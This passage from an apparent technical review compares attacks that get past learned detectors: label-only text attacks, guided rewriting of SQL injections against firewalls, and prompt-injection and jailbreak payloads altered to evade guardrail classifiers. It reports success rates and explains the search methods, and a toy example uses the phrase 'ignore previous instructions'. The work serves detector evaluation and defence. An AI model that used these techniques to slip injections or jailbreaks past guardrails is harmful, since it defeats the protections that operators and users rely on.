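The three label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random start. They succeed more often than the score-based attacks because they change many words immediately, while TextFooler spends about 20 of its 50 queries ranking words. So a few dozen yes-or-no answers are often enough to fool this classifier, and most of the effort goes into making the rewrite resemble the original.

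But many of the rewrites no longer meant the same thing. GPT-4o assigned the right sentiment to 91.5% of the original sentences, but to only 66.2% of LBA's rewrites and 62.4% of HQA-Attack's. BERT may therefore have been right to relabel some of the texts counted as successful attacks. Similarly, a rewritten injection could get past a detector because it no longer works as an injection.

Success rates fall sharply under stricter limits. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared seven label-only attacks with 1,000 queries each. They counted a success only if the attack changed at most 10% of the words and kept a similarity measure at or above 0.9. Success rates on news items ranged from 9.8% to 32.5% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Guo and colleagues counted any reversed label as a success, and their label-only attacks fooled BERT on 87.7% of news items with 300 queries.

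Different attacks also succeed on different texts. Chen and colleagues searched for a sequence of three attacks in which each one tries the texts that the previous ones failed on, all within the same 1,000 queries. On questions from Yahoo, the sequence fooled a fine-tuned language model 56.5% of the time. A sequence of the three attacks that had done best individually fooled it 49.5% of the time, apparently because those attacks tended to succeed on the same texts.

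Neither way of counting quite fits injections. An attacker doesn't need to keep 90% of the words, but does need the payload to work. If a grammar guarantees that every rewrite of an SQL payload is equivalent, the attack can end after the first stage, as soon as a random version passes. The later stages are more useful for prompt injections, where restoring each word makes the model more likely to follow the injected instructions. All these attacks must start from a text that passes. Finding one was easy with sentiment classifiers, but it could take very many random attempts against a detector with high recall.

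### Learning a substitute for the score

An attacker can do better than random attempts by learning from the payloads that the detector blocks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 random payloads pass. If 200 of the 1,000 contain a certain construction, and 16 of those pass, the pass rate is 8% with the construction and 0.5% without it. Each verdict is only one bit, but the attacker can learn from all of them together to generate more payloads with this construction.

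ML-Driven, a method Appelt and colleagues developed for testing web application firewalls, automates this reasoning. It generates SQL injections from a grammar, submits them and records which ones pass. It then splits each injection into the parts the grammar built it from, and trains a decision tree or a random forest to estimate from those parts the probability that an injection will pass.

The researchers illustrate this with three injections. The first consists of parts 1, 2 and 3, the second of 1, 2 and 4, and the third of 4 and 5. The firewall blocks the first two and passes the third. A decision tree trained on these results predicts "blocked" if part 3 is present. If part 3 is absent, it predicts "passed" when part 5 is present and "blocked" when it is not. Three examples are too few to trust this rule, since part 1 or part 2 could equally explain why the firewall blocked the first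 two. ML-Driven therefore generates new variants of the injections with the highest estimated probability of passing, submits them, and retrains the model on all the results so far.

The estimated probability takes the place of the missing score. It can differ between two injections that the firewall blocks, so the search can prefer the more promising one. But the model can learn to estimate it only if some of the early injections pass, because otherwise all the training examples have the same label.

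Appelt and colleagues tested ML-Driven on ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, and on a proprietary firewall at a financial institution. Together, the firewalls protected three open-source and 44 proprietary web services. An adaptive version, which generates more variants of the most promising injections, outperformed random generation and two existing testing tools. The aim was to find as many different passing injections as possible so that administrators could repair the firewall's rules, rather than to find a single one in the fewest queries.

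The method needs only verdicts, so it could also test a learned detector. Qu and colleagues tested their own SQL rewriting attack, AdvSQLi, using only yes-or-no labels. Prompt injections have no grammar comparable to SQL's, so an attacker would have to choose other features, such as phrases or the type of document around the instruction.

### Transfer from an open model

An attacker who can't see the target's score can also use the score of another, open detector, if an attack developed on it transfers to the target. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the attacker never queries the target during development, doesn't know its training data, and gets a single attempt.

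Transfer works when both models rely on similar cues. A second toy detector gives "ignore" a weight of 1.8, "previous" 1.6 and "instructions" 1.5, with the same constant of −3.0. It gives the original command a score of 0.87, almost the same as the first detector's 0.88. Replacing "ignore" gets the command past the first detector with a score of 0.475, but the second gives it 0.55 and blocks it. If the attacker also replaces "instructions", the scores fall to 0.15 and 0.23, and both detectors let it through. An attack that only just gets past one model may fail on a slightly different one, so an attacker who plans to transfer it has reason to lower the score further.

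Maheshwary and colleagues tested whether texts altered to fool one model also fooled others. They used film reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither:

| Task | Altered to fool | Tested on | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | convolutional network | 89.2% | 85.0% |
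| Film reviews | BERT | recurrent network | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Film reviews | recurrent network | convolutional network | 89.2% | 73.6% |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | ESIM | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | InferSent | 84.0% | 38.5% |

The attacks on BERT transferred well to other models on sentence pairs but hardly at all on film reviews. One possible reason is that they changed almost 17% of the words in the sentence pairs and only about 3% in the reviews. The attack keeps the text as close to the original as it can, which leaves little margin for fooling another model. The tasks also differ in length and number of classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Changes in meaning are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since human evaluators gave 92% of the altered sentence pairs and 96% of the altered reviews their original labels.

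Kuleshov and colleagues found moderate transfer on Yelp reviews, which is closer to the film-review results. Attacks may transfer even less between models that take different inputs. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* that an attack optimised against a detector that reads a language model's internal activations lowered a separate text classifier's recall only from 0.625 to 0.600. Hackett and colleagues have tested transfer to prompt-injection detectors directly.

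Even weak transfer can be useful to an attacker who has several attempts. If each attack developed on the open model had an independent 10% chance of passing the target, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 88%. The real figure is probably lower, because attacks developed on the same model tend to exploit the same weaknesses. The attacker can make the attempts less alike by using several open models. Any text that passes can then serve as the starting point for a label-only search on the target.

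## How do SQL injection detectors fare against guided rewriting?

SQL injection suits guided rewriting better than ordinary text does, because the rules of SQL determine which rewrites leave a query's result unchanged, and attackers can test rewrites on their own database. Two attacks, one published in 2020 and the other in 2024, got past every learned detector they were tested against, though in some tests the 2024 attack succeeded on only about a quarter of the payloads. Most of those detectors were small networks or feature-based models, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

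### Many spellings of one query

A database splits a query into tokens and arranges them in a tree according to the grammar of SQL. A change that doesn't affect the tree doesn't affect the result. SQL keywords, for example, can have any mix of capital and small letters, and the gap between two words can be a space, a tab or a line break. Take the harmless query

`SELECT name FROM users`

The query's two keywords have ten letters in total, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to capitalise them. With three choices for each of the three gaps, there are 27 ways to space the query. That makes 27,648 spellings, and the database returns the same names for each.

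A detector can neutralise changes to case and whitespace by lowercasing its input and treating all whitespace alike. In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, Musoke, Badii and Ashlam (2026) used embeddings from DistilBERT, whose tokenizer does both. Their detector caught 99.74% of 2,291 injections, and exactly as many after they randomised the case or replaced spaces with tabs. An attacker therefore needs rewrites that are harder to undo, such as replacing an expression with another with the same value.

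A rewritten query may not be equivalent to the original even if both return the same results from a test database. For example, the conditions `age > 30` and `age > 31` select the same rows if nobody in the table is 31. A grammar that permits only equivalent replacements gives a stronger guarantee, if its rules are correct.

### Following the lowest score

Demetrio and Costa (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, start from a payload that the detector blocks. Their attack stores versions of it in a priority queue, a list that always puts the lowest score first:

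1. Score the original payload and put it in the queue.
2. Take the payload with the lowest score and apply random rewrites to produce several new versions.
3. Score these versions, and add those that score lower than the payload they came from.
4. Stop if a version scores low enough to pass. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the original scores 0.99 and two of its rewrites score 0.97 and 0.98. The attack continues from the one at 0.97. If all further rewrites of that version score higher than 0.97, the attack can go back to the one at 0.98 and continue from there. But step 3 discards any version that scores higher than its parent, so the attack would miss the pair of phrases described earlier, which lower the score only when the attacker rewrites both.

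Demetrio and Costa tried this on nine detectors from three families, which differ in how much of a query's structure they retain:

- WAF-Brain works with characters. Its recurrent network reads five characters and predicts the sixth, and correct predictions count as signs of an attack.
- Four token-based detectors count how often each kind of token occurs and ignore the order. They are a naive Bayes model, a random forest and two support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.
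- Four versions of SQLiGoT represent the query as a graph. Its nodes are tokens, and its links record which tokens occur near each other. An SVM then classifies the graph. The versions differ in whether the links have a direction and whether closer tokens get heavier links.

Counting tokens discards a lot of information. The 20,000 benign queries in the training data produced only 768 different sets of counts, and the 20,000 injections produced 7,963. With directed graphs, the same numbers of queries produced 3,216 different descriptions for benign queries and 12,659 for injections. Benign and malicious queries therefore overlap more in the token-based detectors' features than in the graph-based ones.

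All nine detectors caught between 96.7% and 98.8% of 8,000 unaltered injections. For the attack, Demetrio and Costa chose a single payload that every detector blocked with full confidence. They compared one guided run with the best of 100 unguided runs, which applied the same kinds of rewrites at random without using the detector's score. Confidence fell quickly for WAF-Brain and the token-based detectors. The graph-based detectors withstood all 100 unguided runs, but the guided run got past them too, though it took more effort.

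Demetrio and Costa attribute this to the payload starting on a plateau in SQLiGoT's score. SQLiGoT distinguishes many tokens and describes each with several features, so a single rewrite leaves most of the evidence in place. Regularisation also smooths the score. Small reductions in the score can still add up, but only if the attack keeps them.

A simple model shows how much guidance can help. Suppose the attacker needs ten helpful changes, and each random rewrite has a 10% chance of helping, a 30% chance of doing equal harm and a 60% chance of having no effect. A guided search rejects the harmful rewrites and needs about 100 attempts on average. An unguided run keeps every rewrite, and its chance of ever getting ten steps ahead is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The chance that at least one of 100 such runs succeeds is still less than 0.2%.

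The most resistant version of SQLiGoT used undirected links of equal weight. Its reported accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4.5%, compared with 16% for the two versions with directed links, so its resistance didn't come from blocking more queries. Naive Bayes blocked about 98% of benign queries, which would make it useless in practice, and the attack still got past it.

The experiment used only one payload, so it shows how scores fell in that case but can't establish an attack success rate (ASR). Demetrio and Costa also didn't run the rewritten payloads on a database. They relied on their seven kinds of rewrites to preserve the payload's function, which later turned out to be a weak point.

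### Rewriting the syntax tree

WAF-A-MoLE finds the text to replace by matching patterns of characters, so it misses some possible rewrites and sometimes breaks the payload. For example, a pattern written for `1=1` doesn't match `1 = 1`, and one that replaces the letters "or" also damages the keyword ORDER.

AdvSQLi, an attack by Qu and colleagues, avoids both problems by working on the query's structure. It divides a payload into three parts and leaves the outer two unchanged, because they fit the payload into the application's own query. It turns the middle part into a tree whose leaves are single tokens and whose higher nodes each join their branches into a larger expression. In this tree, `1=1` and `1 = 1` are the same comparison with the same two numbers.

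A context-free grammar then lists the permitted replacements for each node. For letter case and spacing, its rules could look like this:

- keyword → the same keyword in any capitalisation
- gap → space, tab, line break, or gap followed by gap

The last option is recursive. One gap can become two, and each of these can become two more, so a short list of rules allows an unlimited number of rewrites. Other rules rewrite whole expressions in the same way.

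To search this space, AdvSQLi uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. This builds a second tree, in which each node is a version of the payload and each branch is one replacement. The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection follows the most promising branches already in the tree.
2. Expansion adds one new replacement.
3. Simulation makes further replacements up to a limit and gets the detector's response to the result.
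4. Back-propagation adds this result to the record of every version along the path.

At a version v, selection chooses the next version v′ with the highest value of

Q(v′)/N(v′) + c·√(2 ln N(v) / N(v′)).

Q is the total reward so far, N is the number of visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours versions it has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited v ten times. From there it chose version A eight times, with an average reward of 0.5, and version B twice, with an average of 0.3. If c is 0.5, A gets 0.88 and B gets 1.06, so the search chooses B next. If c is 0.1, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.45, so it chooses A.

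By default, AdvSQLi runs ten rounds of this before committing to a replacement, and it makes at most ten replacements. Because each simulation tries several replacements in a row, a change that raises the score can still get a good reward if later changes lower it. The search can therefore find the pair of phrases that WAF-A-MoLE would miss.

### How often AdvSQLi succeeded

Qu and colleagues tested the attack on WAF-Brain and on two networks they trained, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). They used 1,000 test injections from each of two public collections, HPD and SIK. Each ASR below is the share of initially blocked payloads for which the attack found a version that got past the detector. "Random" uses AdvSQLi's rewrites without the tree search.

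| Detector and threshold | Collection | FNR before attack | WAF-A-MoLE | Random | AdvSQLi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain, threshold 0.1 | HPD | 0.1% | 75.6% | 97.3% | 99.97% |
| WAF-Brain, 1% FPR | SIK | 62.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CNN, 1% FPR | HPD | 0.1% | 9.3% | 7.9% | 26.5% |
| CNN, 1% FPR | SIK | 0.1% | 25.2% | 12.5% | 36.0% |
| CNN, 0.1% FPR | SIK | 0.2% | 44.1% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
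| LSTM, 1% FPR | HPD | 0.1% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| LSTM, 1% FPR | SIK | 0.0% | 36.5% | 20.6% | 78.8% |
| LSTM, 0.1% FPR | SIK | 0.1% | 42.6% | 27.5% | 91.4% |

WAF-Brain was a poor detector on these collections even before the injections were rewritten. At a 1% FPR, it missed 31.3% of the unaltered injections in HPD and 62.5% in SIK. At a 0.1% FPR, it missed 91.5% of those in SIK, so the 100% ASR there applies only to the 8.5% that it had caught.

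The CNN and the LSTM are more informative because they missed almost nothing before the attack. Their high recall didn't predict how they would perform under attack. A network's design doesn't determine its robustness either, since the attack success rate against the LSTM was 78.8% on SIK and 23.6% on the other collection at the same false positive rate. The SIK payloads may offer more places to rewrite, or the LSTM may have learned weaker cues from them.

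Raising the LSTM's threshold from 0.025 to 0.105 lowered its false positive rate on SIK from 1% to 0.1% but increased the attack success rate by almost 13 percentage points. Both thresholds are far below the common default of 0.5, at which all the successful rewrites would also have gone undetected.

AdvSQLi and random rewriting use the same replacements, so the difference in their ASR comes from the search. The search tripled the ASR on the CNN in HPD and on the LSTM at the stricter FPR. The comparison with WAF-A-MoLE is harder to interpret because the two attacks also use different sets of rewrites. Allowing 20 replacements instead of ten only raised AdvSQLi's ASR on the CNN in HPD from 26.5% to 27.0%. For the payloads that were still detected, either the grammar contained no version that would evade the detector or the search couldn't find one.

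### Did the rewritten payloads still work?

Qu and colleagues separately tested whether the rewritten payloads still worked. They wrote 100 payloads by hand and built six vulnerable web services by combining two versions of MySQL with three back ends. Each attack produced about 10,000 rewrites, and the team compared each rewrite's result with the original payload's. All of AdvSQLi's rewrites worked, but half of WAF-A-MoLE's no longer worked after four steps.

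This affects how to read the table, because its ASRs count every version that passed, working or not. If half of the versions that WAF-A-MoLE got past the LSTM were broken, its ASR would fall from 42.6% to about 21%. That is only an illustration, because broken and working versions may pass at different rates, and the default attack takes up to ten steps. Qu and colleagues didn't run the payloads from HPD and SIK, because they had no matching databases. They acknowledge that their test can't guarantee equivalence in every case.

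### Firewalls in commercial use

The same team tested six commercial firewall services and the open-source ModSecurity, placing each in front of a deliberately vulnerable website and sending the payloads in four request formats. The ASR, again measured only on payloads that the firewall had initially blocked, ranged across formats and collections from 14.4% to 99.7% for the commercial services and from 9.6% to 58.3% for ModSecurity.

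Much of this variation had little to do with rewriting. For one service, the ASR on the same collection was 14.4% in one format and 99.7% in another, which suggests that the firewall failed to parse some requests properly. Some services also let through more than 60% of the original injections. According to Qu and colleagues, most of the vendors rely on hand-written signatures, so these rates are weak evidence about learned detectors.

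The results suggest how much seeing the score helps an attacker. The commercial firewalls returned only verdicts, and random rewriting achieved roughly two thirds or more of AdvSQLi's attack success rate on every one of them. Against the LSTM at a 0.1% false positive rate, where AdvSQLi saw the score, random rewriting achieved less than a third of AdvSQLi's success rate. The targets differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the earlier point that a sophisticated search gains little when most changes make no visible difference.

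Qu and colleagues reported the flaws to all seven providers, and three had mitigated them by publication. The figures therefore describe the firewalls as they were when tested, and a new test could give quite different results.

### Attackers that learn which rewrites to use

Reinforcement learning can replace the search with an agent that learns from many payloads which rewrite to try next. *SSQLi* (2023), a system from Sichuan University, represents each payload by nine features of its purpose and method, along with a record of the rewrites in it. The agent chooses among 14 kinds of rewrites and receives a reward based on the detector's verdict.

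The tests covered eight learned detectors and two firewalls. Nine of the ten caught more than 99% of the attacks before rewriting. After rewriting, the detection rate fell below 5% for an SVM and an LSTM, but stayed at about 60% for an ensemble, which combines the votes of several weaker models. The agent could take up to 100 steps per payload and trained for 50 passes over the data, so training could require up to 5,000 queries per payload. The study does not report what share of the rewritten payloads still worked.

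These results also conflict with those of Qu and colleagues on which method is better. In *SSQLi*, WAF-A-MoLE had only a slight effect on the detectors, while reinforcement learning did very well. In the AdvSQLi tests, reinforcement learning did worst, getting only 12.5% of payloads past the LSTM at the stricter FPR, compared with WAF-A-MoLE's 42.6%. But Qu and colleagues had to reimplement the reinforcement learning method, and they gave it one query per step while WAF-A-MoLE could use several. The two studies also used different rewrites, so neither shows which method is better overall.

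Another approach is to generate new injections instead of rewriting blocked ones. In 2024, Alqhtani, Alghazzawi and Alarifi, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against SQL Injection Detection Model*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces examples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. At most 6% of the generated injections got past a neural detector. The low rate is unsurprising because a GAN learns to imitate its training data, and the detector should also flag faithful imitations of known injections.

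A replication of an attack on cross-site scripting detectors gives the clearest evidence on whether learned attacks preserve function. In cross-site scripting, a related form of injection, the attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script, which a visitor's browser then runs. In *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025) trained agents against three small neural detectors that had caught every attack in their test set. The agents got between 98.3% and 99.7% of their rewritten payloads past the detectors.

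The team then inserted each successful payload into a test page and checked whether it still changed the page's structure. Only 6–7% of the payloads failed this test in the form the attacker sent, but 93–98% failed in the form that reached the classifier. The detectors replaced every token outside their small vocabulary with the same placeholder. The rewrites had raised the share of placeholders from about 6% to 44–47%, which left little of the attack for the classifier to recognise.

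This was a real weakness, since most of the payloads sent to the browser were intact, but a developer could easily counter it by blocking inputs with too many placeholders. Pasini and colleagues therefore retrained the agents with a penalty for any payload that no longer worked after the detector's preprocessing. The new agents still got 96.9–98.1% of their payloads past the detectors, and at most 0.11% of the successful payloads failed the test in preprocessed form, so the attack didn't depend on the placeholders. However, a payload can pass the test by changing the structure of a page without doing what the original script did.

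### Language models as payload generators

Large language models can write SQL injections without training on a particular detector. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, compared several ways to make them do so. Their program RADAGAS retrieves notes on known techniques and gives them to the model as context. In RefleXQLi, one model plans and writes a payload and another criticises it. GenSQLi, an earlier method that they reimplemented, gives the model templates. The team tested the results on WAF-Brain, on a CNN and on several rule-based firewalls, and ran them against a MySQL database:

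| Generator | Passed WAF-Brain | Passed CNN | Passed ModSecurity, least strict | Worked in MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional testing tool, simulated | 38.2% | 50.7% | 12.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 60.3% | 51.2% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| GenSQLi | 57.0% | 57.4% | 16.3% | 37.0% |
| RefleXQLi | 85.8% | 70.0% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
| RADAGAS with DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 0.3% | 61.0% |
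| RADAGAS with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 60.5% |

These are shares of all generated payloads, so they aren't comparable with AdvSQLi's ASRs, which start from payloads that the detector blocked. The CNN also let through half of the conventional tool's payloads, so much of the language models' success reflects a weak detector.

Based on the figures, between 53% and 61% of the payloads from RADAGAS with DeepSeek-R1 both passed WAF-Brain and ran successfully. The range for RefleXQLi is 14–28%, even though 85.8% of its payloads passed. These percentages include repeated payloads, and only 30% of those from RADAGAS with DeepSeek-R1 were unique.

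The rule-based firewalls did much better, perhaps because RADAGAS draws on known techniques that their rules already cover. But the comparison leaves out false-positive rates, and a strict rule set can catch more attacks just by blocking more traffic overall. Better starting payloads also helped the attacker. When Karakoc and Yilmaz gave RefleXQLi eleven chosen payloads to build on, 50.2% of its output passed ModSecurity at the least strict setting, and 98.4% worked in MySQL. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) combines rules and learning by training a model on the output of ModSecurity's rules.

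Their language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably produce more working payloads. None of the generators used the target's score, so an attacker with access to it could likely do better still. But the learned targets were research prototypes from 2018 and 2019, so this tested fairly recent attackers against old detectors.

### Do newer detectors do better?

Newer detectors do well on fixed sets of rewrites. The worst of five standard rewrites reduced the recall of Musoke and colleagues' DistilBERT-based detector from 99.74% to 96.38%, so it missed about 83 of the 2,291 injections instead of six. That is still a low false negative rate, but applying a single rewrite in the same way to every payload increased the misses fourteenfold, without any search.

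Musoke and colleagues also report 99.77% accuracy under a gradient attack. The attack changes six numbers that pass between the parts of the detector, so, as they point out, the result doesn't measure resistance to rewritten queries.

Other recent evaluations have similar limits. *Detection and Mitigation of SQL Injection-based Attacks in Web Security* (Shetty, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 98% accuracy for an ensemble that uses 20 hand-made features. Its test set contains 600 disguised injections from the same sources as the 2,400 in the training set, so the result mostly shows that the detector recognises kinds of rewrites from training. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) combines BERT with a graph neural network and assesses robustness with a sensitivity analysis on perturbed inputs. It would be interesting to see whether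 the graph helps against guided rewriting, as a graph helped SQLiGoT against random rewriting.

These results can't show that the newer detectors are more robust than the older ones. The CNN and LSTM in the AdvSQLi tests also caught nearly all unaltered injections, and SQLiGoT withstood 100 random runs before a single guided run got past it. Musoke and colleagues have released their models and test data, so other researchers could run AdvSQLi against the released detector at a fixed false positive rate and check every successful payload on a database.

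## How well do prompt-injection detectors withstand these attacks?

Rewriting a prompt injection is less predictable than rewriting SQL, because no grammar guarantees that a language model will treat two wordings alike. The attacker has to get the new text past the detector and check that the model still follows it. Many tests measure only whether the text gets past the detector, and their results range from almost no effect on detection to almost complete failure of the detector. In the smaller number of tests that also run the model, rewriting often weakened the injection, but attackers who searched for texts that got past the detector and still worked on the model usually found them.

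### Changed characters and changed words

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors, one each from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Vijil, and two from Protect AI. They used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its own safety rules. They altered characters in these prompts according to fixed rules and, separately, applied eight word-level algorithms, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. Five detectors returned scores, while Microsoft's returned only a verdict.

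Nvidia's detector covers only jailbreaks. These are the results for the other five (A to E) on injections, averaged over the changes in each family:

| Detector | Missed unaltered | Passed after character changes | Passed after word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| B | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| C | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| D | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| E | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |

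A and B caught almost every unaltered injection, and they resisted changed words far better than changed characters. C resisted changed characters better than changed words. A good result against one family of changes is therefore little evidence of how a detector will do against the other. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the examples each detector was trained on. The averages understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the most effective change in a family. One character change got every prompt past every detector, including C.

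However, the success rates seem to include prompts that the detector had already missed, because the percentages for Microsoft's service correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of all 476. E passed 95.2% of injections after word-level changes, but it had missed 61.7% before them, so the changes got only about another third of the prompts past it. This difference is approximate because the figures for unaltered injections are consistent with percentages of a larger set of 650 attacks, from which the team selected the 476.

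On jailbreaks, the word-level averages ranged from 12.7% to 65.2%. Hackett and colleagues think long prompts, such as jailbreaks, are harder to disguise by changing single words. The results for D and E fit this explanation, since both passed far fewer altered jailbreaks than altered injections. But A and B passed more altered jailbreaks than altered injections. D and E had also missed far fewer jailbreaks than injections before any change, and that difference, rather than length, could explain their results.

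Hackett and colleagues also tested a limited form of transfer, using one of the open detectors to rank the words in each prompt before attacking Microsoft's service. Averaged over the eight algorithms, the ranking raised the success rate modestly, from 63.8% to 70.0% on injections and from 13.0% to 14.6% on jailbreaks, or about one more jailbreak prompt out of 78. The attacker still had to send the altered prompts to the service to see which ones passed. They assumed no limit on the number of these queries.

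Like Shire and Kim, they counted an attack as successful if the detector passed it. They checked whether altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement. In one of their published examples, the algorithm replaced the word that made the request sensitive, which made the request milder, so a detector may be right to pass it.

### A threshold carried over to new attacks

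An attacker doesn't need to rewrite anything if the detector already misses that kind of injection. *Confidently Wrong* tested this with the same three detectors as in the experiment on wording and context. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector blocked 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then left it unchanged for five collections of text. One contained the standalone prompts themselves, and another was NotInject, which has no attacks. These are the FNRs on the four collections with attacks:

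| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 standalone injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| 60 with harmful wording, in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 150 with harmless wording, in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| 396 jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The detectors missed more than half of the attacks even in the collection used to set their threshold, so moving to new data was not their only problem. They did well on jailbreaks, which probably resemble their training data most closely.

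ProtectAI-v2 blocked clean documents more often than documents with injections, so judging it by its FNRs alone understates how poorly it performed. It blocked 40% of the clean documents, 35% of those with a harmfully worded injection, and 31% of those with a harmlessly worded one. An operator can't fix this by changing the threshold. To block only 1% of clean documents, ProtectAI-v2 needs a threshold of almost 1, at which it misses 98–99% of the injections. At the same 1% FPR, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses 68% of the harmfully worded injections and 96% of the harmlessly worded ones.

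Qwen2.5-7B, a language model acting as judge, missed 80.5% of the harmlessly worded injections in documents when its threshold was also set on standalone prompts. This failure is easier to fix, because the model blocked only 0.1% of clean documents and gave a random document with an injection a higher score than a random clean one 91% of the time. An operator could therefore lower the threshold and catch more injections at an acceptable false-positive rate.

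Biswas also measured how low the missed attacks scored. The severity S is the average of 1 − f(x) over all attacks x that the detector misses, where f(x) is the detector's score for x. If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010, then S is 0.995. Across all collections and detectors with at least ten misses, S was between 0.990 and 0.999, although the FNR ranged from 1% to 97% across the whole table. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they classify it as harmless with near-certainty.

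Part of this result follows from the low thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so S must be greater than 1 − t, which is 0.996 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2. Biswas acknowledges this but points out that the misses scored well below the thresholds. In the least extreme case, an S of 0.990 means an average score of 0.010, about half the threshold of 0.021. An operator who sends doubtful inputs to a human reviewer, for example those that score between 0.2 and 0.8, would still not catch any of these misses.

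Calibration error, a standard check on a detector's scores, can stay low even when the detector misses attacks and scores them near zero. It groups inputs by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of attacks in it. Among N inputs, m such misses can add at most about m/N to the error, so ten among 10,000 add at most about 0.001. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on documents with harmfully worded injections, the calibration error was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

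The injections that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Biswas gave the 210 documents with injections to two language models, which followed 41% and 43% of the injections. The injections these two detectors missed worked 38–44% of the time, and the ones they caught worked 37–46% of the time. The two detectors let through between 53% and 68% of the injections that worked, and the smallest detector let through 97–98%.

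### Evading the detector and still working

Those injections were unaltered. Rewriting an injection to lower its score can also make it less effective, because the words that raise the score are partly the words that make the model obey. Suppose an attacker has three wordings of the same command, with these invented rates:

| Wording | Passes the detector | Obeyed if it passes | Passes and works |
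|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Polite request | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Vague hint | 99% | 5% | 5% |

An attacker who looks only at the detector will choose the vague hint and do slightly worse than with the direct order. The polite request works best, but the attacker needs feedback from both the detector and the model to find it.

Biswas's automated rewriter used only the detector. For each of 91 injections, a language model wrote four full paraphrases that were supposed to keep the instruction, and the program selected the one with the lowest score. Biswas then tested the selected paraphrases on Qwen2.5-3B:

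| | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that passed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewrites that passed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Originals that worked | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Rewrites that worked | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Rewrites that passed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Biswas emphasises the last row, which means that about one injection in six became a working attack that the detector let through. But many of the originals had already got past the detector and worked. If getting past the detector and working are independent, as the earlier comparison of missed and caught injections suggests, about 23% of the originals did both against Prompt-Guard-2 and about 25% against ProtectAI-v2. An attacker who replaced every original with its rewrite would then have had fewer successes, so rewriting makes sense only for injections that the detector blocks.

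The loss also depended on the command. All 13 injections that told the model to substitute emoji originally worked. After rewriting, nine of them passed ProtectAI-v2 and still worked, but only four passed Prompt-Guard-2 and still worked. No rewrite succeeded in three other categories, where the originals rarely worked. These differences are rough estimates because each category had only 13 injections. Biswas considers the overall rates a lower bound, since a better rewriter or more than four attempts would probably raise them.

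Changing characters can also make an injection less effective against the target model. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) reports that a language model with 8 billion parameters and a protective prompt followed 43% of plainly visible injections, but only 20% after one kind of character change and 1% after another. When a preprocessing step cleaned up the text, the success rate for the more disruptive change rose from 1% to 32%, presumably because the model could read the command again. Some of the altered prompts that got past detectors in the tests by Hackett and colleagues may therefore have been harmless to the model behind them, though models differ in how well they read altered text.

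*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may show another case of this trade-off. RedVisor adds a small trained module to a language model. The module writes an analysis that points out any injected sentences, and the model then answers the user with this analysis in its context. The attacker had white-box access and used GCG, a gradient-guided search for tokens, to find a suffix that would make the module report no injection. On Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the sentences RedVisor pointed out and the actual injection fell from 0.94 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of injections that the model obeyed rose only from 3% to 5%. Results on two other models were similar, with this share rising from 4% to 7% and from 3% to 4%.

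Liu and colleagues infer that the suffixes garbled the injected command, so it failed even when RedVisor didn't flag it. That is plausible, but an overlap of 0.82 means RedVisor still found most of the injected text, which could explain the low success rate by itself. Running the same suffixes on the model without RedVisor would help distinguish the two explanations. The search also optimised only for a benign verdict, not for preserving the command, so it is a weak test of what an attacker could achieve by optimising for both.

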